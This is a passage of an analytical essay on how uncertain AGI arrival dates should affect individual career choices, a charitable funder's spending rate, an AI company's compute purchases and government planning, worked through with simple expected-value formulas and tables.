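Ord gave his figures before METR reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If the report led him to double his estimate of the chance that AGI arrives within five years, from 20% to 40%, the book would have to be about 1.67 times as good as the short project, up from 1.25. He could still decide to write the book after a change that large.

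Forecasters with very different medians may also agree about a two-year project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. To be worth choosing, a project due at the end of 2028 therefore has to be 1.25 times as good as a short one on Erdil's figure, and more than twice as good on Kokotajlo's. If it is three times as good, both would choose it unless Kokotajlo's figure is above 67%.

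### Why Jurkovic wants results within a year

Jurkovic's median for superintelligence is early 2028 if nobody slows development, and he expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027. If the leading company has not learned to make its systems safe by then, he thinks that in many cases only a pause or much slower development, starting within 6 to 12 months, could prevent a catastrophe. On his forecast, a campaign for a pause therefore has to succeed before AI takes over the research, well before superintelligence, whereas Ord's book can be useful until transformative AI arrives.

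He recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, and lobbying California for a law or an executive order. If an incident about ten times as severe as a recent one involving the AI company Hugging Face happens within six months, he would also lobby Congress and the Trump administration. He wants outside technical experts to measure AI progress and how companies use their computing power, which would lay the groundwork for a pause. He would still keep some people on alignment and control research in case superintelligence comes soon anyway.

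One-year plans can finish late too. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, looked into working on AI safety legislation in California, surprised by Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people do so. New California laws usually take effect the following January. If supporters need a law to work within 6 to 12 months, they have to add an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Otherwise, they have to use the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. The state has already approved a mandatory register of AI auditors, but it will not start until 2029.

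Executive orders are quicker. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend measures that included mandatory outside verification and kill switches. But someone would still have to turn those recommendations into rules.

Suppose a law has a 10% chance of taking effect in time, and a book has a 20% chance. The book is the better choice if it would be worth more than half as much as the law. People often discount only the slow project when comparing it with a fast one, which makes the fast one look better than it is.

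Jurkovic's forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down, though he advises people to try, which would give everyone more time if it worked. Suppose an author has a 20% chance of having five years if there is no pause and a 70% chance if there is one, and the chance of a pause is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%, so the book has to be 2.9 times as good as the short project rather than 5 times. An author who uses a no-slowdown date in the calculation will give up too many long projects.

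Jurkovic's own forecast date for AGI has moved a lot since he published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in December 2024. That piece defines AGI as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022.

| When he gave the forecast | Median date for AGI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | 3 years 10 months |
| November 2026 | End of 2027 | 1 year 1 month |

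In a February 2026 note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he wrote that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too high and that AI had affected the world less than he expected. METR's report was the main reason he moved the date back in November. Someone who began a three-year project in February would have thought it more likely than not to finish in time. By November, with over two years of work left, it was more likely to finish too late.

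His advice changed even though his forecast date ended up where it began. In 2024 he expected the US government to take tight control of AI companies in late 2026 and outside researchers to lose most of their influence, so he urged people to join the few places that would still have some. The government has not taken such control. He now considers outside assessments of AI companies among the most promising technical work, and one such assessment changed his own forecast. A plan built around a detailed scenario can fail within two years even if the scenario's date turns out to be right.

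### What the calculation leaves out

The simple formula assumes that the short project is sure to finish, that the long one yields all its value at once, and that work has the same value whenever people do it. The next table relaxes one assumption at a time and again shows how valuable the long project must be, as a multiple of the short one's value. Calculations that need a probability for each year assume that the chance of AI arriving, if it hasn't already, is the same in each of the five years.

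| Change to the calculation | 80% chance of having five years | 20% chance of having five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 5 |
| The short project takes a year and may also finish late | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| The long project pays off in five equal yearly parts | 1.14 | 2.4 |
| The long project keeps a quarter of its value if it finishes late | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| The short project is worth double because few people now do such work | 2.5 | 10 |

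The last row matters most under Ord's forecast. He expects more people to work on AI safety and governance later, so an extra person adds more today, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late. Someone who accepts Ord's dates and considers a book worth three short projects would do better to choose a short project if today's shortage of people makes it more than 2.4 times as valuable as it would otherwise be. A person can therefore accept Ord's dates and still follow something like Jurkovic's advice.

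Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) generalises this point by weighting the probability of each arrival date by "leverage", the difference that work would make if AI arrived then. Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that work for early dates has real advantages, because it is more concrete and helps when society is least prepared. Critics of his essay add that such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work meant for late dates is often useless if AI comes early. Still, some long projects also have very high leverage, so work for early dates isn't obviously the better choice.

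Ord's examples of high-leverage work are projects that grew. He and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance when Ord met him ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it.

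Ord picked these projects with hindsight, knowing they had succeeded, so the *V* in the formula should be an average that also includes organisations nobody joined and fields that never formed. Growing projects also produce most of their benefit late. An organisation that doubles its membership every year gains half its members in the final year, so it would lose more of its benefit if AGI arrived early than the table's third row suggests. A doctoral student who publishes a useful paper each year is better protected against an early arrival.

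Some work keeps part of its value after the deadline. Ord thinks even a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant new graduate and need between six months and 20 years of experience, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. In 2024 Jurkovic allowed for about a year after AGI when people and AI systems might still work together. Such a delay would help someone training for a senior government job more than someone whose research is meant to make the first superintelligent systems safe.

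The later transformative AI arrives, the less the world will look like today's. If it arrives in 2035, two US presidential terms will have passed, different companies may lead, and China may have used 13 years of American export controls to build its own chip industry. Starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but Ord says the project could be the most important of all if transformative AI were ten years away. He advises people planning for late dates not to compromise their principles to please whoever now runs the leading AI companies or the government, and not to say things that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years.

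### When a wide forecast becomes an excuse

Ord warns against picking whichever date is convenient, and expects many government ministers to do so once an expert explains how uncertain the dates are. Waiting for better evidence is no safer, because only crude emergency measures will be available when that evidence arrives.

His critics reply that a wide distribution makes the mistake easy. Someone who hears "between 3 and 100 years" can carry on as before and feel that the forecast supports them. One critic complains that much research on problems other than alignment would help only if AI came late, and that hardly any of it considers how to solve those problems if AI came soon. The bias can also favor short timelines. A doctoral student who is tired of their thesis, for example, has a reason to prefer Jurkovic's dates.

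In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a good plan must not assume that superintelligence will arrive after 2027 and must have a fallback in case it doesn't arrive in 2027. He gives a Superhuman AI Researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

Hardly any single project meets both conditions. A book that takes five years to write fails if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and a campaigner who has used up every favour and all their savings on a one-year push has no fallback. A group of people can meet both, and under Ord's forecast they should do about as much as Mowshowitz asks. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so a group that accepts his distribution but has no project that would help by then is ignoring part of it.

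### Why a community can do both

A person who splits each week evenly between a book and a campaign may do neither well enough to matter, but a community can have one member write and another campaign. Ord told Wiblin that he objects to blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He does not mind individuals choosing that horizon, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the date of AGI as certain and let everyone choose the same one.

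A simple model shows how much this changes the effect of a forecast. Suppose 100 people divide themselves between short and long projects, and long work is worth twice as much as short work if it finishes in time. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so four times as many people achieve only twice as much. The group does best by dividing people in proportion to the square of each kind's expected value.

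| Chance of having five years | Long work compared with short | Best split of 100 people | Best choice for one person working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 to 1 | 72 long, 28 short | Long |
| 20% | 0.4 to 1 | 14 long, 86 short | Short |

When the chance of having five years falls from 80% to 20%, a lone worker should switch entirely from the five-year project to the one-year plan. A community of 100 should move 58 people and keep 14 writing books, even though those books will probably come too late. If all 100 followed the advice that is right for a lone worker, nobody would be left on the long projects.

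The main difficulty with Jurkovic's advice is that it addresses most nontechnical people at once, but a reader can't tell whether it applies to them without knowing what everyone else is doing. It is sound for the next person who reads it, especially if only 15 people are working on California, where another 15 would double the effort, but it would be wrong for the last long-term researcher in the field.

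People also disagree about how much current work already assumes early AGI. Ord suspects that professionals working on AI risk are betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it, though he admits that the full range of their work is hard to see. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic believes that most nontechnical safety workers aren't doing anything likely to help within 6 to 12 months. All three could be right, because a three-year project is aimed at early arrival by Tsvi's standard but is far too slow by Jurkovic's. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests measuring how much of the community's effort goes to each range of dates, which would do more to settle this disagreement than another forecast.

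Delaney also proposes that people at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. An official can influence a decision next month, but a 16-year-old mostly can't for years, so the futures in which AI arrives soon have little bearing on what that student should study.

This debate predates the current forecasts. In a 2022 post that Delaney lists among the relevant past work, Simeon Campos discussed how governance strategies should differ depending on when AGI arrives. For AGI before 2030, he preferred influencing companies because he expected national governments to do little that would help. He also favoured riskier strategies and advised against warning the general public about the danger.

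One reader objected that people should have a distribution over AGI dates, not "a timeline". The reader argued that moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points, and that high-risk gambles look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole distribution, but said this would take too many resources for individuals and most organisations, who should instead pick a year by which to have solved their part of the problem.

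Campos was right that one person needs a working deadline, but the reader was right that a small forecast revision should change it only a little. In Ord's distribution, the chance that AGI will have arrived rises from 20% at five years to 50% at about twelve, or roughly four percentage points a year. Bringing all his dates forward by two years would cut the chance of having five years before AGI from 80% to about 71%. To be worth choosing, the book would then have to be 1.4 times as good as the short project instead of 1.25 times.

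Another reader told Campos that governments would certainly get involved if AI came close to AGI. So far both look partly right. Jurkovic still puts persuading companies first on his list, as Campos did. But California now requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, so people who gave up on all government work in 2022 would have missed an opportunity there.

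### Which choices are costly to reverse

The calculations so far treat a career choice as final. Suppose a student is about to start a five-year doctorate that would be worth 3 if finished in time, but could first spend a year on a campaign that is worth 1 and can't be postponed. If the student does the campaign first, the doctorate will be finished six years from now instead of five.

If the chance of having five years before AGI arrives is 80%, and the yearly chance of arrival stays the same after that, the chance of having six years is about 77%. Starting the doctorate now is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Taking the year out is worth 1, plus about 2.3 if the university holds the place. The student should join the campaign only if the chance that the university will hold the place is above about 61%. If the chance of having five years is 20%, starting now is worth only 0.6, and the student should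 join the campaign even if the university won't hold the place.

So a student who leans towards Ord's dates should find out about deferral before deciding. A student who is confident of much earlier dates has little need to. A guaranteed place helps most when a student doesn't know which forecast to believe, because it makes the year out a good choice under either forecast.

Other choices also differ in how easily they can be undone. Following Jurkovic's 2024 advice to "speedrun everything" carries little risk when it means applying directly for a job instead of first spending a year earning credentials, because a rejected applicant can still earn them. Leaving a government career after ten years is harder to undo, because a former official may not get back the same rank or the trust of colleagues.

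Taking on debt because you expect AI to arrive soon becomes more expensive the longer AI takes. When someone offered Jurkovic a $10,000 bet on the date of superintelligence and mentioned bank loans as an alternative, he declined the bet and said that people in AI safety should probably avoid debt because it could jeopardize their security clearances. He also advised against working much longer hours or neglecting one's health, even with three years to go, because people will need to be healthy when AI progress is fastest. Someone who puts off having children because of a forecast, as some readers of *AI 2027* did, should set a date to reconsider and not let each new forecast extend the delay.

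## Deciding how fast to spend: a charitable funder and an AI company

Money is easier to divide than a career, because a charitable fund can spend some this year and save the rest. The fund's main risk is that AGI arrives while most of its money is unspent. An AI company buying computing power has the opposite risk, because it can go bankrupt if it buys more than its customers want. The two can therefore be right to spend at very different speeds even if they share a forecast.

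### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how quickly a funder should spend. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion at the time, and wants the best chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The funder tries to maximise

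∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*.

Here *p*(*t*) is the timeline forecast, the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*. *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well, given the research and influence built up by then. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, mostly reflects the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

Two of the inputs favour spending slowly. Cook and Corlouer thought the available capital was growing by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% within a decade or so. Rushing is also wasteful because returns diminish, and doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Other inputs favour spending sooner, since influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it, and money left over when AGI arrives does no good. Early research loses about 3% of its value a year, while early influence loses half in under three years.

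The table shows the best average spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the fund each year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, so they fall in roughly 2034, 2044 and 2054.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, because *Q* follows an S-shaped curve. Additional preparation achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the first flat part of the curve. With decades to go, it can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part, but with only eight years it has to start trying to get there immediately.

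Funders were then spending at most 3% a year. At medium difficulty, the best spending schedule scored 39% higher than spending a steady 4% a year if the median AGI forecast was 2030, and 12% higher if it was 2050.

The direction of this advice is more reliable than the percentages. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent only five minutes on some of his estimates. When he replaced his single guesses with ranges and ran many simulations, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even with an aggressive timeline. The author says this model is wrong, though perhaps still right "in the ways that matter." So the choice of model can change the best rate as much as the choice of date can.

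Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is that it barely includes other people's work, even though universities and companies might do most of the research over several decades without the funder.

### Dividing a budget by arrival period

A simpler rule needs only a forecast and a pencil. Suppose a fund sets money aside separately for each period in which AGI might arrive, and only the money for the actual period does any good. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a period's budget is worth the same. If AGI arrives in period *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the fund gives that period a share *xᵢ*, the expected value is

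Σ *pᵢ* log *xᵢ*.

An extra dollar for period *i* is worth *pᵢ*/*xᵢ*. If this value were higher for one period than for another, moving a dollar to the period with the higher value would help, so in the best split the value is the same for every period. The shares add up to 1, and so do the probabilities, so each share must equal its probability.

Money may matter more in some periods than in others. If *wᵢ* is the weight for period *i*, representing what the previous section called leverage, that period's share becomes *wᵢpᵢ* divided by the sum of *wp* over all periods.

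The table applies the rule to a $100 million fund. It uses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts, which Ord split by presidential term for Forethought.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Equal weights | Money counts double in the current term | Money counts half in the current term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | $28 million | $44 million | $16 million |
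| Next term | 35% | $35 million | $27 million | $41 million |
| The term after | 13% | $13 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Later | 24% | $24 million | $19 million | $28 million |

A funder might count money spent in the current term double because few others are paying for urgent work, or half because new organisations can't hire in time to help. With equal weights, the fund would spend about 13% of its original money a year between December 2026 and January 2029, within Cook and Corlouer's range.

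The fund should change this plan only if it gets new evidence about when AGI will arrive, not merely because time passes. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, $72 million remains and the three remaining probabilities rise in proportion, so the rule still gives $35 million, $13 million and $24 million.

### What a wrong forecast costs the funder

With logarithmic returns, spending in shares *x* when the true probabilities are *p* is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − exp(−Σ *p* log(*p*/*x*)) of the budget. The table compares three plans if the forecast is right, and if the whole forecast should be shifted one presidential term later or earlier. The true probabilities are 0%, 28%, 35% and 37% in the later case, and 63%, 13%, 8% and 16% in the earlier case. The last two figures in the earlier case are a guess about how the long tail divides.

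| Plan | Forecast right | AGI four years later | AGI four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares equal to the forecast | 0% | 36% | 24% |
| A quarter for each period | 5% | 26% | 28% |
| 97% for the next term, 1% for each of the others | 81% | 89% | 95% |

A funder who ignored the forecast and divided the money equally would lose only 5% if the forecast was right, and would do better than one who followed the forecast if AGI came four years late. Putting nearly all the money into the most likely term is a far bigger mistake, even with a perfect forecast.

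Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found something similar with the full model, using a funder who is unsure whether the median date for AGI is 2027 or 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of 2039 and learns that 2027 is right can improve the score by about 40% by changing the schedule. In the opposite case, the improvement is about 20%. Shifting confidence in either date by less than ten percentage points makes little difference. But if making AGI safe is hard, the largest loss comes from being wrongly confident in the early date, presumably because the funder has already spent the money by the time it discovers the mistake.

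### Early spending that also helps later

The budget-share rule fails when money spent now is still useful in later periods. Suppose there are only two periods, early and late, and each dollar spent early also does as much good in the late period as *s* dollars spent then. If *p* is the probability of early AGI, the best early share is

*p*/(1 − *s*),

up to a maximum of the whole fund. For the current presidential term, *p* is 28%. If half the value of early work lasts, the fund should therefore spend 56% of its money this term instead of 28%. If 72% or more lasts, it should spend everything.

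Cook and Corlouer's figures for how quickly work loses value give a rough estimate of *s*. After four years, research keeps about 89% of its value and influence about 37%. Over the same period, money invested at 8.5% a year would grow by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing by that growth gives an *s* of about 0.64 for research and 0.27 for influence. The early share is then about three-quarters for a fund that supports only research and 38% for one that supports only influence. Three-quarters is probably too high, because the formula ignores the waste from spending so much in two years.

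Funders can make this judgement project by project. As Forethought points out, research aimed at early AGI also trains people who can work on other problems if AGI comes late. A detailed plan for reducing risk with today's techniques is likely to become outdated sooner. Backing candidates for junior political office is more useful if AGI comes late, since they may need a decade to reach an influential position.

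### How fast the largest funder is spending

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to the field of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The funder has shortened its grant investigations and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

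The head of this grantmaking gives shorter timelines as one reason, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AGI comes late. One team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates. Staff time is now the main limit. If a funder grants money faster than its staff can assess proposals, its returns will fall more steeply than a logarithm implies.

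Outsiders can't easily compare $1 billion a year with the model's percentages. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about a sixth of the organisation's $17.8 billion, or $3 billion, was meant for AI in 2021, when it spent $80 million. Spending $1 billion a year would be 34% of that $3 billion, close to the model's highest figure. But the fund has presumably grown a good deal since then, so the true rate is probably much lower.

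Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors, which is a reason to spend sooner whatever one thinks about AGI. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives an example in which others will donate $1 million to a charity this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 could give it all this year or half in each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's total but only 1% to next year's. This corresponds to a higher weight for the present in the budget-share rule.

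Coefficient Giving and its main donors are applying the same reasoning to global health, which has little to do with AI safety. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that they are bringing this spending forward because they expect more money later and because charities need time to grow. A rise in AI safety grants is therefore weak evidence about when a funder expects AGI.

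Much of the expected money depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely those companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and the guesses he collected were around 10% or higher. Such a crash would probably coincide with slower AI progress, when a funder would need its reserve for late AGI. If the $24 million for "later" is in AI shares, an 80% fall leaves less than $5 million. One of Chen's commenters suggests that funding may matter much less in that case. A funder who disagrees should keep the reserve in other assets.

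### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave roughly even odds that extremely capable AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why, given that forecast, Anthropic was buying computing power more cautiously than its rivals.

Amodei answered that he was more certain about the technology than about when customers would pay for it. Large companies have to get new software through legal and security checks and then roll it out to thousands of staff. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or five at most. But a company has to reserve data centres one or two years ahead.

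Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion. Amodei said if he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company.

Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses would not need to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on AI research. A rival with more computing power would then pull ahead. Amodei replied that extra computing power brings diminishing returns in research, and that the rival might go bankrupt first. His reply is a reasonable defence of caution about revenue, provided AI research does not speed up so much that a short lead becomes decisive.

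### The rule for buying under uncertain demand

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *F* be the chance that demand turns out lower than the amount bought. One more unit is wasted with probability *F*, at a cost of *O*, and needed with probability 1 − *F*, in which case not having it would cost *U*. The company should keep buying until the two expected costs are equal, which happens when

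*F* = *U*/(*U* + *O*).

If overbuying costs four times as much per unit as underbuying, *F* is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The company should buy enough for the 20th percentile of demand and expect to run short four times out of five.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue sees a 40% chance that revenue will grow tenfold a year for two years, to $1 trillion, a 35% chance that it will grow fivefold a year, to $250 billion, and a 25% chance that it will grow threefold a year, to $90 billion. The 20th percentile is $90 billion, so the company should base its purchases on that revenue, although it thinks $1 trillion is the most likely outcome.

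Under the same rule, a company and a funder should treat one forecast differently. At four to one, a unit is worth ordering only if the chance of needing it is at least 80%. Suppose the company would need a giant data centre only once AGI exists. On the Kokotajlo forecast, the chance that AGI will have arrived by January 2037 is only 76%, so the company should not yet order the data centre for any date before 2037. It loses little by waiting, because it can place the order a year or two ahead, once the evidence is better. The funder, with equal weights, plans to spend 63% of its money by January 2033.

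### Where the four-to-one ratio could come from

Ordinary profit margins don't justify so much caution. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic thus took in a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing power. Buying a dollar's worth too little loses it just over $1 of profit, and buying a dollar's worth too much loses it $1. These losses are about equal, so the company should buy for the median.

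Long contracts make overbuying more expensive. If surplus computing power stays idle for five years and a shortage lasts only one, the ratio is nearly five to one, and the company should buy for the 18th percentile. If demand arrives only a year late, the surplus is soon useful and the ratio stays near one to one. The company can also use surplus capacity for research in the meantime, which lowers the ratio further.

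The AI company could also go bankrupt. The table shows one year's revenue minus computing costs. It uses the invented growth forecast and assumes $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing power.

| Company buys for revenue of | Revenue is $90 billion (25%) | Revenue is $250 billion (35%) | Revenue is $1 trillion (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | +$45 billion | +$45 billion | +$45 billion | +$45 billion |
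| $250 billion | −$35 billion | +$125 billion | +$125 billion | +$85 billion |
| $1 trillion | −$410 billion | −$250 billion | +$500 billion | +$10 billion |

Buying for $250 billion, the median, gives the best average result, but whether the company can afford it depends on its cash. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company published before selling shares. A company with that much could survive three years of losing $35 billion a year, but not a fourth. It would fail within a year if it had bought for $1 trillion and revenue was either of the lower figures. Buying for the 20th percentile would therefore be too cautious for such a company unless revenue might stall for four years or more.

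### How the caution turned out

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that revenue and usage had instead grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Revenue therefore tripled in three months, when the plan had allowed for less than a doubling. Anthropic ran short of computing power and turned to a data centre belonging to Elon Musk, a competitor. The shortage doesn't prove that Amodei bought too little, since a company that buys for a low percentile should expect to run short most of the time.

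By autumn the company was much more exposed to the opposite mistake. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company must pay cloud providers much of what it has promised even if its customers use little, and that many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its $900.9 billion total from a November filing and includes both leases and purchases. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

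Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level through 2030, the company would take in about $286 billion, $166 billion less than it owes. Its cash would cover most of that gap but not all, even before paying staff. Anthropic could survive a stall of a year or two, but probably not one of four years unless it could rent out its spare capacity. In a slump that deep, other AI companies would probably have spare capacity too.

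### Computing purchases as evidence of belief

A company's purchases depend not only on its AGI forecast but also on how much cash it has, how long its contracts run and how quickly it expects customers to pay. Two companies with identical forecasts could buy very different amounts because one is richer. Spending therefore isn't necessarily a more honest forecast than leaders' speeches, though people often treat it as one. Patel's question rests on the same idea, that someone who really expected a country of geniuses would buy far more.

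Large purchases are just as ambiguous about when a buyer expects AGI. Anthropic's obligations to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. At $2 of revenue per dollar of computing power, covering them would take about $213 billion a year in revenue, roughly three times the third-quarter rate. Amodei told Patel he found it hard to see how the industry would not be earning trillions before 2030. But someone who expects no AGI before 2040 could have signed the same contracts if they thought today's AI would keep gaining customers.

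## Planning in government: scenarios, investments and triggers

Governments usually take longer to act than funders or companies. In 2022 the Pentagon asked one of its offices to oversee the responsible use of AI in the military. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A government that waits for forecasters to agree may therefore be unable to respond once they do.

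In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to find the best policy for one date. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and needs long preparation.

Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the review's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Some inconsistencies remain. For example, one chapter gives Gemini 3 Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, as about 85%, while a table in the next chapter rates AI well below expert level on the same test. Reports written by people contain such errors too, but a ministry should check a figure before relying on it.

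### What scenarios can and cannot replace

An official who reads that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some date learns little about whether a new law would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the forecast dates would change if a government invested more or reached an agreement with a rival.

They also play down the choice between near dates, calling the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence" in a footnote. That is reasonable for an official deciding whether to prepare at all, but wrong for one deciding what to build. The US defence law for fiscal 2026, for example, tells the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, the framework is due in June 2027, a year and a half after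 the law passed, and the first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028. The Pentagon will have had two years of practice if AGI arrives in 2030, but may not have assessed any systems if it arrives in 2027.

Scenarios don't remove the need for probabilities, because many plausible futures would matter and a treasury still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

### Which signals to trust

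Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence that officials are likely to see.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power may not produce more capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the forecasters are an unrepresentative group |
| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
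| Specific AGI dates | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Even so, two of the signals rated high seem overrated, because many forecasters rely on the same METR data and large investments are weak evidence of when a company expects AGI.

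A government forecast can also change what it predicts. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly chips improved, then became a target that chipmakers planned around. An official AGI date could similarly help agencies coordinate, or encourage companies and rival states to race.

### Sorting policies by their dependence on dates

Investments in technical staff, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other strategies make sense only for certain arrival dates, such as strict near-term safety rules if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

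Sarma and colleagues then base the timing of each policy on the evidence relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research should be steady, because stopping and starting wastes years of work. Help for workers can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages.

They put few figures on lead times, so the table below takes some from other cases.

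| Type of policy | Example | When to act | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful under any date | A public body that tests AI systems | Now | Possibly years, since the Pentagon office had filled under a third of its posts after about four |
| Useful only if AGI is near | Strict safety rules for developers | When early dates are likely enough | About two years before the first checks, if the US defence law is typical |
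| Response to a demonstrated ability | Tighter security for a model that can help design a pathogen | When a test finds the ability | Almost none, so testers need legal access to the model beforehand |
| Continuous investment | Training researchers | Now, at a steady rate | About five years for a doctorate |
| Response to economic effects | More generous unemployment insurance | When many people lose jobs to AI | Short if the money and payment system are ready, years if they aren't |

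The last row shows why a government that responds to evidence must sometimes act before the evidence arrives. It can delay the extra payments until people lose their jobs, but it has to pass the laws and build the system before then. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that retraining may not be enough if AI takes over many kinds of office work at once. They also concede that many of their proposals would come too late if AGI arrives on the earliest credible dates, so they conclude that governments should start immediately and favour whatever they can finish quickly.

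### The cost of preparing and the cost of waiting

People who favor planning around early AGI dates often compare the two possible mistakes. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and officials may write rules in a panic. If the government prepares in the 2020s and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, it will have paid early for experts and testing equipment that it can still use.

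The opposing argument is that preparation has drawbacks too, and that these are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and restrictions on open models can leave a few companies in control. Badly written rules may stop people from using AI for defence. They may also discourage researchers from pursuing inventions, and nobody can count the ones lost this way.

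Comparing the mistakes can also justify almost any precaution. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *r* of a disaster that would do harm *H*. It is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is greater than

*C*/(*r* × *H*).

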